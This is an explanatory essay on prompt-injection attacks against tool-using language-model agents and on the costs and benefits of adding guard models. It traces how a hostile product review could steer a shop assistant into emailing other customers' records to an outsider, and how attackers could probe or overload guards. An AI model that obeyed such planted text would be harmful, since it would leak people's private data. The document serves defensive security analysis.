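# Prompt-injection defences in language models with tools, and the attack surface they add

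## Prompt injection in models with tools, and the defences placed around them

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment (a "token") from the text it has received, and developers steer it by writing instructions into that text. An attacker can supply text without taking part in the conversation if it arrives in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a database record. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It matters most for agents, which are language models that work on a task in several steps and act through tools. Tools are functions the model can call, for example to query a database, send an email or run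 code.

No known training method makes a model immune to prompt injection, so many developers use additional models to check its inputs and outputs. These models also read the attacker's text, so they can be attacked too.

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do something else. Willison, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and if a program pastes a visitor's input directly into an SQL query, the visitor can insert a command.

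In early demonstrations of prompt injection, the attacker typed instructions directly to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, planting the instructions in content the model retrieves. They built a test assistant on GPT-4 that could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up an address book and store notes, all using prepared content. The planted instructions steered the assistant, and in one scenario an incoming email made it forward the same email to the user's contacts. Planted text also worked on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ended a session when a user typed a known attack but did not react when the same words were in a web page. The paper demonstrated these attacks but left measuring their success rates to later work.

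### One stream of text

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the programmer fixes the query's structure first and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database can never run the input as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with similarly separate inputs for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to two causes. Natural language lacks the kind of grammar that lets a parser tell code from data in SQL, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, goes further and argues that the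 comparison is misleading, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

How well a given model keeps the two apart is something one can measure. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model *g* as a function with an instruction slot and a data slot. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short extra instruction *x*, the probe. The separation score is the average difference *D* between the model's outputs when the probe sits in the data and when it sits in the instructions:

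sep(*g*) = E [ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

A model that joins its two slots into one string scores zero, since both placements yield the same string. In practice, Zverev and colleagues check the output for a word that shows the model answered a question inserted in the data. For example, the task might be to judge the mood of a paragraph that also contains a question about the name for a group of crows. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the paragraph. On 9,160 such items, no model they tested reached high separation, and better prompts or further training either helped little or made the model less useful. The tested models are now old, so these scores are out of date.

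In newer chat models, tags mark which text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and training teaches the model to give these roles different authority. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags varied, the probe could learn only their effect. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening and found that style affected the 'reasoning' signal more than the tags did. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probe assigned an 85% probability of reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user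 tags. They found the same pattern in other models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the measured role confusion, from 2% in the lowest band to 70% in the highest.

Does this have to be so? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim a proof that it does, at least for models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. Part of it rests on a standard result about guessing which of two sources produced an observation. If both are equally likely, the best possible guesser errs with probability

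P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions and 1 when these never overlap. Any overlap means some error. For single words the overlap is obvious: "write" has the same numerical representation in a developer's instruction and in a customer's review. A model acts on later internal states, however, which also reflect position and tags, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. Nor does an error above zero have to be a large one. The preprint is best read as a precise account of what a guarantee would require, and it exempts systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) leaves the matter open, listing the separation of instructions from data as a research problem to solve "if attainable" and most current approaches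 as best-effort heuristics.

### A shop's assistant, step by step

A chatbot that obeys the wrong instruction gives a wrong answer, which a reader can often check and discard. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. David C suggests estimating the damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools. An agent can also make this error when there is no attacker. Zverev and colleagues show an email client, built on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, whose only task was to summarise messages and whose instructions forbade it to obey them. When a friendly note about a team event asked its recipient to reply with a confirmation, the client sent one.

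A hypothetical online furniture shop has a website assistant that can read customer reviews, query the customer database and send email. Someone has posted a review of an oak table that includes, among remarks about the wood, an instruction to look up other customers' records and send them to an outside address. In the simplest build, the assistant's database account can read every customer's records and the email tool accepts any recipient. A customer who has bought the table signs in, asks whether other buyers found it hard to assemble, and requests her delivery date by email.

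1. The program loads the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the tools. The shop wrote both, so this text is trusted.
2. The program adds the customer's message. Untrusted text enters here, because anyone with an account can type anything, and an honest customer may paste in a passage from somewhere else.
3. The model calls the review tool, and the program adds the reviews of the table to the stream. Untrusted text enters again, from strangers to the conversation. The hostile review is among them.
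4. The model writes a database query, and the program adds the rows that come back. The shop's own system filled in the delivery date. The name, the address and the note to the driver hold whatever a customer typed at the checkout, so they are untrusted too.
5. The model writes an email and calls the email tool. Everything it has read so far can influence the recipient and the wording. If the shop also lets the assistant read replies, the mailbox is one more entrance.
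6. The program stores a summary of the conversation for the customer's next visit. If the review has coloured the summary, its content comes back in a later session in which nobody looks at the review at all. Greshake and colleagues produced this effect with the notes of their test assistant.

If the assistant follows the instructions in the review, the query at step 4 fetches other people's records and the email at step 5 sends them outside the shop. The customer may still receive a good answer about her table.

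The risk depends a good deal on how the assistant is built. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, analyse a very similar furniture retailer and judge the risk from the shop's own data to be low, assuming that the chatbot's lookup excludes product reviews. That assumption does not hold for the assistant described here. In a separate case, an agent that answers questions from SQL databases, they treat database content as insecure wherever outsiders can modify it, which includes the note to the driver.

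### Where the defences sit

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues divide defences into those in the model, those that rely on the user and those in the surrounding system. A defence's exact position is a better guide to what it adds than these categories, because it determines what text the defence reads and what it can do. Here, a guard model is a separate model, or a separate call to the same model, that judges whether an input, a tool result or a proposed action is safe. A deterministic control is a rule enforced by ordinary code, such as a database permission, whose outcome does not depend on a model's judgement.

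| Defence | What it reads | What it can stop in the shop | Privileges it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions | Everything the assistant reads | Obedience to the review | All of the assistant's, being the same model |
| Marking untrusted text | The review, as a string to wrap in markers | Obedience to the review, if the model respects the markers | Control over how text reaches the assistant |
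| Guard model on inputs | The customer's message | An instruction typed or pasted by the customer | Refusing a message |
| Guard model on tool results | Reviews, database rows, incoming email | The review, before the assistant reads it | Withholding or editing results; sight of customer records |
| Guard model on proposed actions | The query or email, often with part of the conversation | The query for other customers' records, or the email that carries them | Blocking an action |
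| Risk rating by the assistant's own model | Everything the assistant has read, the review included | An action that the model itself rates as dangerous | All of the assistant's, plus influence over when a check takes place |
| Deterministic control | Fixed fields, such as a customer number or an address | Any query or email outside the rule | Enforcing the rule |

Training and marking add no further models. Training of this kind, usually called "instruction hierarchy", reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and Syed and colleagues note that its evaluations mostly tested models on their own rather than agents at work. Marking ranges from plain tags around a review to learned signals. For example, *LTBD* (2026) inserts four special markers around the trusted and untrusted parts and trains only the markers' numerical representations, leaving the model itself unchanged. Any marking works only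 if the model treats the marked text as intended, and the findings of Ye and colleagues on tags are a reason for caution. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary.

Guard models come in two main types. A classifier guard returns a score or a label, while a reasoning guard writes out an analysis before its verdict. Either type can be used at any of the three positions in the table, but the position affects which attacks it can catch. A guard on inputs misses the attack because it receives only the customer's harmless question about a table. A guard on tool results receives the review that contains the attack. A guard on proposed actions can catch an attack whatever route it took, but if it receives only the email and its recipient, it may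 be unable to tell whether the customer asked for the email to be sent. Giving it the whole conversation would include the review, which could then manipulate the guard too.

The objection to all such guards is nearly as old as the term "prompt injection". In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), Willison argued that an attacker can write instructions to the guard as well as to the model behind it, and that a filter that works 99% of the time is inadequate for security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He gave no measurements, and he allowed that 95% might be enough for some applications. Greshake and colleagues argued that a guard that has never learned to follow instructions is less likely to be fooled in the same way as the assistant, but may be too weak to recognise a disguised attack. The measured success rates of guards depend heavily on whether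 the attacker knows about the guard.

In a risk-rating scheme, the model rates the risk of each action it proposes. The surrounding program runs low-risk actions immediately and holds high-risk ones for a person or a further check. The rating takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the relevant material, but injected text in that material can also distort the rating. If an instruction hidden in a review leads the model to treat sending out records as part of its task, it presumably also makes the model more likely to rate that action as routine.

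Deterministic controls rely less on the model. The shop can tie each session to the customer who signed in, so that the database returns only her rows whatever query the model writes, and it can restrict the email tool to the address on her account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the database restriction for their retailer. Both rules hold even if the review has taken complete control of the assistant, but they don't control what it writes, so the customer may still receive a false delivery date or a link the attacker chose. Syed and colleagues add two other drawbacks: fixed rules make an agent less flexible, and somebody has to foresee every unsafe action. David C would still put more design effort into these controls than into keeping malicious text away from the model, and some design patterns extend the idea.

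People can serve as a check too, by confirming each sensitive action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones.

### What a guard model adds to the shop

In computer security, a system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into it or get something out of it. Defence in depth is the use of several protective layers, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Guard models are usually added to a system as defence in depth, but they are also part of its attack surface.

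Suppose the shop buys a guard model from an outside company and uses it to check every tool result, including each review and database row, before the assistant sees it. This helps because an attacker must now deceive two models instead of one, a point Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make in general terms.

In the oak-table request, the hostile review reaches two models, and the second, the guard, has its own instructions, alarm threshold and vendor updates. If the vendor retrains the guard on texts collected from clients, anyone who can post a review can also contribute to its training data.

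Attackers can also exploit the guard's output. They can do little with a bare label but more with a written analysis, particularly if the program passes the analysis to the assistant to explain why a review is missing. Words from the review then reach the assistant through a component it has instructions to trust. If the shop's website shows when the guard has refused something, an attacker can also post variations of a review and see which ones get through.

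The guard must also receive the database rows to check them, so the shop now sends customers' names and addresses to the vendor, which may keep copies in its logs. A thief may now be able to steal this data by breaking into the vendor's systems instead of the shop's.

Finally, the assistant now depends on the guard's answer, so the shop has to decide what the program does when no answer arrives in time. It can fail open, which lets the text through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks the text and leaves the customer without a reply. An attacker who can slow the guard down can get unchecked text through if the program fails open, or shut down the assistant if it fails closed. Kellogg (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations*, adds that retrying failed checks can turn a small disturbance into a chain of failures, much as repeated requests bring down an overloaded database.

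Guards can cause trouble even when there is no attack. A false positive is a harmless input or action that a guard flags as harmful. Willison's 2022 example was a translation service whose filter rejects an article about prompt injection. Furniture reviews are also hard to filter because honest ones are full of commands, such as "order the larger size", "tighten the bolts last" or "ask for the other delivery firm". A guard strict enough to catch every hostile review will probably remove some honest ones too, and the customer will get a poorer answer about her table.

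How much each of these matters depends on what the guard is allowed to do. If it can only withhold reviews, it cannot itself send out customer records, and deceiving it leaves the shop as exposed as it was before it bought the guard. If it can rewrite results, or release an email that another check has stopped, an attacker who deceives it gains a capability the old system did not have. To judge whether the guard lowers its total risk, the shop has to weigh the thefts the guard prevents against the leaks, stoppages and false alarms it makes possible. The guard prevents fewer thefts if it tends to miss the same reviews that fool the assistant.

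## When another layer lowers risk and when it adds risk

Whether an extra layer protects the furniture shop depends on what the attacker wants. A hostile review must get past every layer between the review page and the email tool to make the assistant email other customers' records to a stranger, so each added layer is another chance to stop it. But an attacker who wants to put the assistant out of service, or steal the customer data that passes through the layers, has to break only one of them, and each added layer gives that attacker another target. A single guard model can therefore lower the risk of the email attack while raising the risk of an outage or of data being stolen from a layer.

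### Every layer or any layer

Suppose the shop has two guards, each of which misses 10% of hostile reviews. (The rates in the worked examples here are illustrative.) If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one guard doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, 1% of hostile reviews get past both. A third independent guard with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%.

When one broken layer is enough, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one layer fails. For independent failures it is

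P = 1 − ∏(1 − qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the chance that layer *i* fails and ∏ multiplies the terms for all the layers together. If four layers each give no answer 0.5% of the time, and the program fails closed, the assistant is out of service about 2% of the time. False positives build up in the same way over a long task. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls interrupts 18% of the harmless tasks that need 20 calls.

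The formula also applies to repeated attempts. If 1% of attacks get past all the guards, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent. If a guard always gives the same review the same score, reposting a refused review achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better than 63% chance of success over 100 attempts.

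If the program instead fails open, a guard with miss rate *m* that times out on a share *q* of checks lets through m + (1 − m)q of the attacks.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use the internet's 13 root name servers to show that the same set of machines can be strong against one attacker and weak against another. The service survives as long as one server works, so an attacker who tries to physically destroy the sites needs close to 13 times the effort of destroying one. Having to guess a separate password for each server also multiplies the work, but if all the servers share a defect, attacking the extra ones takes almost no more effort. If corrupting one server is enough to subvert the others, the 13 servers become a "series system", in which a single failure breaks the whole.

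A system can also combine several guards by vote. Suppose three independent guards each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. If any one of them can block a text, together they miss 0.1% of attacks and wrongly flag 3% of harmless texts. If two must agree, they miss 2.8% and wrongly flag 0.03%. A team that finds its guards too strict can therefore require two to agree, which reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The trade-off is this favourable only if the guards err independently.

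### Correlated failure

Correlated failure is the tendency of two layers to fail on the same inputs, which makes their combined protection weaker than multiplication suggests. If two guards have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and φ is the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that both miss is

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two guards each miss 10% of attacks and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both. Adding the second guard therefore cuts the number of successful attacks roughly in half, whereas it would cut the number to a tenth if the misses were independent.

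In N-version programming, separate people write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority's output counts. Software engineers once hoped that versions written this way would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a small anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on the same million random cases.

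Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent on paper but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that ordinary testing may remove the mistakes unique to one program and leave the shared ones. The second suggestion is a concern for anyone who buys two guard models, because vendors who tune their guards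 on the same public collections of attacks would tend to fix the same failures and leave the same others unfixed.

The experiment used one small problem, and the programmers were mostly students with less than a year of outside experience. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused their critics of misdescribing the experiment. The original paper had said that N-version programming was less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, but had not called it useless. Littlewood and Strigini add that the multi-version systems in such experiments were still much more reliable on average than single programs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of one program now that language models write code cheaply.

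Random test cases differ from attacks, because nobody chooses them to do harm. To see what an attacker's choice does, one needs to know which attacks each guard misses. Littlewood and Strigini work this out for intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer or network for signs of an attack. For a particular attack *x*, let θ_A(x) be the chance that detector A misses it and θ_B(x) the chance that detector B does. Averaged over all the attacks that arrive, these give the overall miss rates Q_A and Q_B. The model assumes that for any one attack the two misses are independent. Even so, over all attacks,

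P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where P(x) is the probability of attack *x*, and the covariance, cov, is positive if the attacks that A tends to miss are also those that B tends to miss. In some experiments on N-version programs the covariance dwarfed the product before it.

The 5.5% above could arise if about 18% of hostile reviews carry a disguise that each guard misses 55% of the time, and both guards catch everything else. Each guard then misses 10% overall, and both miss about 5.5%. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time and get past both guards 30% of the time. The rate rises because the attacker controls P(x), even though neither guard has become worse. If the second guard's weakness instead lies in a different 18% of reviews, it still misses 10% overall, but each guard catches everything the other misses, so nothing gets past both,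 whichever disguise the attacker uses.

Average benchmark scores are little help in predicting how two guards will perform together. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the two best detectors may not make the best pair. They recommend measuring detectors by category of attack, and complain that published evaluations often gave only averages. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. A shop can tolerate more failures than an aircraft, but its test results go out of date faster because attackers change their methods.

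### The case for layers

A second guard can still help. Littlewood and Strigini point out that when an alarm from any one intrusion detector counts as a detection, adding another detector can only increase the share of attacks detected. The same holds for guards that can only block. The dispute is over how much a second guard helps and what drawbacks it brings.

How much protection another layer adds depends on how it differs from the others. The weakest kind of difference, which Littlewood and Strigini call separation, only keeps the layers away from common causes of failure. For example, the shop might run its two guards on different machines and buy them from different vendors. At best, separation makes the guards fail independently, and they will usually fall short of that because both still read the same review. Under forced diversity, designers deliberately use different methods, such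 as a classifier guard beside a reasoning guard. Under tailored diversity, they also make each layer strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

The shop can get some tailored diversity by placing its guards at different points. One guard reads the reviews and looks for instructions. Another reads only the assistant's proposed email, its recipient and the customer's request. Disguising an instruction as a remark about furniture might fool the first guard, but it doesn't change the recipient's address, which the second guard still sees. If the attacker alters the email to make it look innocent, the theft becomes harder to carry out. Such a pair might even miss fewer attacks than it would if the guards failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that some combinations of fault-finding procedures have done this in experiments.

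Detecting attacks may be worth as much as blocking them. The 63% chance over 100 tries assumes the shop lets the attacker try 100 times. If it suspends an account after the first blocked review, each account gives the attacker a 1% chance, and success takes 100 accounts on average. If it suspends after the third, the chance per account is about 3%. A guard that misses 1% of attacks is then a serious obstacle, provided accounts take money or effort to open and the attacker has no copy of the guard to practise on. But honest reviewers also trigger alarms, so a person would need to check flagged reviews before the shop suspends anyone.

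Layers can also make an attack harder when each demands separate effort. An attacker who has found wording that works on the assistant must then change it so that it gets past the guard and still works. That may take hours of skilled labour, which is enough to protect a shop from casual attackers. It offers less protection if one method defeats many products, since the attacker only has to develop it once.

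Making the layers more independent lowers the chance that an attack gets past all of them, but raises the chance that at least one is down. If the shop's four layers all run at one vendor and always fail together, they stop the service 0.5% of the time, compared with 2% if they fail independently. Spreading the layers over four vendors also puts customer records in four places.

### How added guards can backfire

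The best-known argument against extra protection comes from research on nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. He gave three mechanisms: one fault can bring down all the components together, people can relax because others are also on watch, and people can take greater risks because they feel safer.

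He explained the first with jet engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine can keep an aircraft in the air if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this catastrophic kind. If each engine fails with probability *p*, and any one working engine is enough to fly, an aircraft with *n* engines is lost with probability

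1 − (1 − 0.4p)ⁿ + (0.6p)ⁿ

The first part is the chance that any engine fails catastrophically, and the last term is the chance that every engine fails quietly. With *p* set at an unrealistic 1% to make the arithmetic easy to follow, the chance of losing the aircraft is 1.0% with one engine, 0.8% with two, 1.2% with three and 1.6% with four. A second engine therefore lowers the risk, but a third raises it above that of a single engine. Sagan reports that Boeing chose two engines for its 777 after this type of analysis.

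An attacker taking control of a guard that can rewrite tool results or release emails is the closest equivalent of the engine fire. There may be a number of such guards beyond which adding more increases risk, and that number may be small.

An extra layer can make people less careful. Sagan observes that people, unlike redundant machine parts, know about one another. Guard models resemble the machine parts, but developers may skip a permission check because they expect the guard to catch the problem. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) cites the Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down.

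Sagan's example of risk-taking is the space shuttle *Challenger*. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals. The night before the 1986 launch, managers at the firm that built the rocket withdrew their objection to launching in cold weather after an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had stiffened both seals. The shop would make the same mistake if it let the assistant email any address because it now had a guard, and the guard then failed on the same review as the assistant.

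Norman observes that the most dedicated workers defeat protections that get in the way of their work, for example by propping locked doors open with wastepaper baskets. False positives have a similar effect: staff who see a guard refuse legitimate orders every day will raise its threshold or exempt whole categories of text, and the miss rate measured before those changes will no longer apply.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a system in which a security shortfall leads officials to hire more guards. In the model, the number of infiltrators is the number of guards multiplied by the chance of infiltration, which rises as hiring outruns the capacity to supervise. Security first improved, then declined before it reached the target. Relaxation made the decline worse. Risk-taking did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. Because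 Ghaffarzadegan wrote these mechanisms into the model, the result shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often extra guards backfire in practice.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, replied that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls, and divided related failures into those in which one failure causes the next and those with a common outside cause. Both kinds occur with guard models. The first occurs when a guard's written analysis passes the attacker's instruction on to the assistant, and the second when a disguised review fools both models. Keeping the analysis from the assistant would prevent only the first. Another critic, Apostolakis, as Ghaffarzadegan summarises him, doubted that an extra guard counts as redundancy unless it could do the required job. By that standard, guards that read only the customer's messages are no backup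 against a hostile review, however many there are.

### Measuring the added exposure

Calling the guard part of the attack surface invites the question of how much surface it adds. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its known bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned the idea into a formal measure with three parts:

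- *M*, the entry and exit points, which are the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send data out, directly or through other code;
- *C*, the channels, such as network connections;
- *I*, the untrusted data items, which are stored things such as files and database records that an attacker can use to pass data in or out.

Each item contributes a ratio of damage potential to effort. Damage potential depends on factors such as the code's privileges, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker must acquire. The measurement consists of three sums of these ratios, one each for *M*, *C* and *I*.

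A guard run by an outside vendor adds to the measured attack surface. The program's call to the vendor is an exit point, because reviews and customer records leave through it, and an entry point, because a verdict comes back. The connection is a channel, and a log of refused reviews is an untrusted data item if the program later reads it. The calculation doesn't count the attacks the guard stops, because the guard changes neither the assistant's privileges nor anybody's access rights. Restricting the assistant's database account to one customer's rows, by contrast, reduces the measured attack surface because it lowers the damage potential.

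So the metric measures what a guard adds but not what it prevents. Manadhata and colleagues explain that a large measurement means an attacker can probably exploit a system's vulnerabilities with less effort or to greater effect, not that the system has many of them. Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* summarises a related proof that, for the same attacker, a larger surface leads to more potential attacks. It does not follow that more of them succeed. Manadhata and colleagues checked their method with a survey of 20 system administrators and an analysis of Microsoft's security bulletins, and applied it to mail and file servers. They had no tool that could trace all the indirect entry points, so their figures were too low. That gap would matter more in the shop, where the review passes through the program, the guard and the assistant before it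 reaches a stored summary.

The danger of an entry point depends on more than its privileges and connections. Language-theoretic security, a school of thought founded by specialists in formal grammars, attributes much of it to the complexity of the input that a program accepts. In 2011 Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that a system cannot in practice be made secure unless its valid inputs are simple to parse. They rank input languages by the machine needed to recognise them. Simple patterns, such as a date in a fixed format, need only a machine with a small, fixed memory. Nested structures need more, and for the most powerful languages no general procedure can decide whether an input is valid. On this view, an attacker's input works as a program that runs on whatever computing power the input handler exposes. The slides *Stopping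 0 Days with Formal Languages* describe any extra power exposed as "privilege given away to attacker".

Judged by the advice to expose no more power than the job requires, a guard model is an odd choice for checking input, because it accepts any text and has no specification of a valid review. A guard that writes out its analysis exposes more power than one that only classifies. The theorems behind this advice concern formal grammars, so they don't apply to reviews, which have none, though the advice is still useful. If the assistant needs only a delivery date from a database row, the program can accept a date and nothing else, so neither the guard nor the assistant has to read the row's note to the driver.

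In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues find two common patterns in input-handling bugs. The checking code may be too weak to test what the program assumes about its input, or two parts of a system may interpret the same input differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe a case of the second pattern, in which one widely used program read only the first of several names in a security certificate field, while a browser accepted all of them. They also say that a network monitor may do more harm than good unless it reads traffic exactly as its target does, because it creates a false expectation of security.

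This conflicts with the advice to make layers different. A guard built on the assistant's own model will read a review much as the assistant does, and will probably fall for the same tricks. A guard built on another model may resist those tricks, but it may also miss a passage that the assistant reads as a command. For the simpler classes of formal languages, one can resolve the conflict by proving that two parsers accept exactly the same inputs, but nobody can prove that for two language models reading English. A guard that checks proposed actions avoids part of the problem, because it can judge an email's recipient without interpreting the review as the assistant did.

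### A break-even calculation

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 10,000 tasks, of which 10 carry an injection. A guard cuts the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal, from 50% to 5%, but it also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless tasks. It therefore prevents 4.5 compromises and blocks about 100 harmless tasks, so it is worth adding if a compromise costs the shop more than about 22 times as much as a blocked task.

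In general the ratio is

f(1 − π) / (π(s₀ − s₁))

where π is the share of tasks that carry an injection, *f* the share of harmless tasks wrongly blocked, and s₀ and s₁ the attack success rates without and with the guard. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Case, per 10,000 tasks | Compromises prevented | Harmless tasks blocked | A compromise must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
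| 10 injections, success cut from 50% to 5% | 4.5 | about 100 | 22 blocked tasks |
| The same, after attackers adapt and restore success to 45% | 0.5 | about 100 | 200 blocked tasks |
| The first case, but with a 1% false-positive rate on each of 20 tool calls | 4.5 | about 1,820 | 400 blocked tasks |
| The first case, but with 100 injections | 45 | about 100 | 2 blocked tasks |

If each blocked task costs the shop £3 in staff time, the guard in the first case is worth having when a compromise would cost more than about £67. After attackers adapt, that threshold rises to £600. A theft of customer records would probably cost more than either amount, so the guard may still be worth buying, but it may not be for an assistant that could at worst give a wrong delivery date.

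The adaptation in the second row comes from an adaptive attack, which is designed or found by search using knowledge of the defence. Experiments are needed to measure how far such attacks restore the attacker's success rate. Adaptation doesn't change the false positives, so a guard can lose most of its benefit while still flagging as many harmless inputs as before.

The table also leaves out the guard's fees, its delays and the harm the guard itself can cause. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance, over the same 10,000 tasks, that thieves break into the vendor, and that such a theft does as much harm as 100 ordinary compromises because it exposes every customer. The expected loss is a tenth of a compromise. That is negligible in the first case, where the guard prevents 4.5 compromises. After attackers adapt, the guard prevents only half a compromise, so the same loss removes a fifth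 of the benefit and raises the break-even ratio from 200 to 250.

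## What antivirus software and network monitors showed

The one-in-a-thousand chance of a theft at the vendor was a guess, because guard models are too new to have much of a record. Antivirus software and network monitors, which also inspect whatever an attacker sends, have a longer record. In *The Death of Defence in Depth*, Zoller (2007) announced a conference talk on antivirus software with the same title plus a question mark, and conceded that the question was bold.

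### Why antivirus engines were easy targets

An antivirus product's engine opens files and looks for malicious code. Koret's conference presentation *Breaking Antivirus Software* (2014) explained what exposes the engine to attack. Engines scan files as they arrive, without waiting for the user to open them. They support many file formats, and each format needs a parser, the code that works out how a file is laid out. An engine also has to examine malformed PDFs that a PDF reader could refuse, because the malformed file may be the attack. Vendors wrote almost all engines in C or C++ for speed, and in these languages a parsing mistake can let a file overwrite the program's memory and take control of the program. Most engines also ran with the computer's highest privileges, so an attacker who took over the engine gained control of the whole computer.

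Many engines also contained emulators, which run a suspicious program on a simulated processor to see what it does. This let an attacker's file run its own instructions inside the scanner, the kind of excess computing power Sassaman and colleagues warned against.

Koret began looking for flaws in the summer of 2013, at first in his spare time. He mainly used fuzzing, feeding a program large numbers of corrupted files to see which ones make it fail. With at most ten machines, he found flaws in 16 engines or products after testing about 19 engines, though he did not remember the exact number tested. The flaws ranged from crashes to complete remote control, so an attacker could have taken over only some of the 16.

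Some antivirus products weakened other software on the same computer. Operating systems load code at unpredictable memory addresses, which makes many attacks harder. Koret found several products that inserted a library with a fixed address into every running program, so a browser or word processor lost some of this protection. The calculations for independent layers leave out the possibility that a new layer weakens the existing ones.

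Many vendors also licensed their engine from another company. F-Secure, G-Data, eScan and others used BitDefender's engine, so their products had its flaws too. Someone who bought two brands for extra safety might have been running the same parser in both.

Avast fixed a flaw and paid Koret a reward, ClamAV and ESET fixed theirs, and Panda fixed some of its own. Koret complained that BitDefender still used fixed addresses after he had published the problem. But he had contacted only a few vendors beforehand, because he thought rich companies should pay for their own audits. Some vendors therefore learned of their flaws at the same time as everyone else.

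### Kaspersky and Symantec

In 2015 Tavis Ormandy, of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, fuzzed Kaspersky Antivirus on a large scale and reviewed its design. He reported dozens of flaws to the company and wrote that any of them could have led to the complete compromise of a user. An attacker could exploit some of the flaws just by sending an email, which the recipient didn't have to open because the engine scanned it on arrival. Kaspersky had also built the affected code without a standard protection that Microsoft's programming tools had offered since 2002. Ormandy praised the company's "record breaking response times", although many of the flaws were still unfixed when he published.

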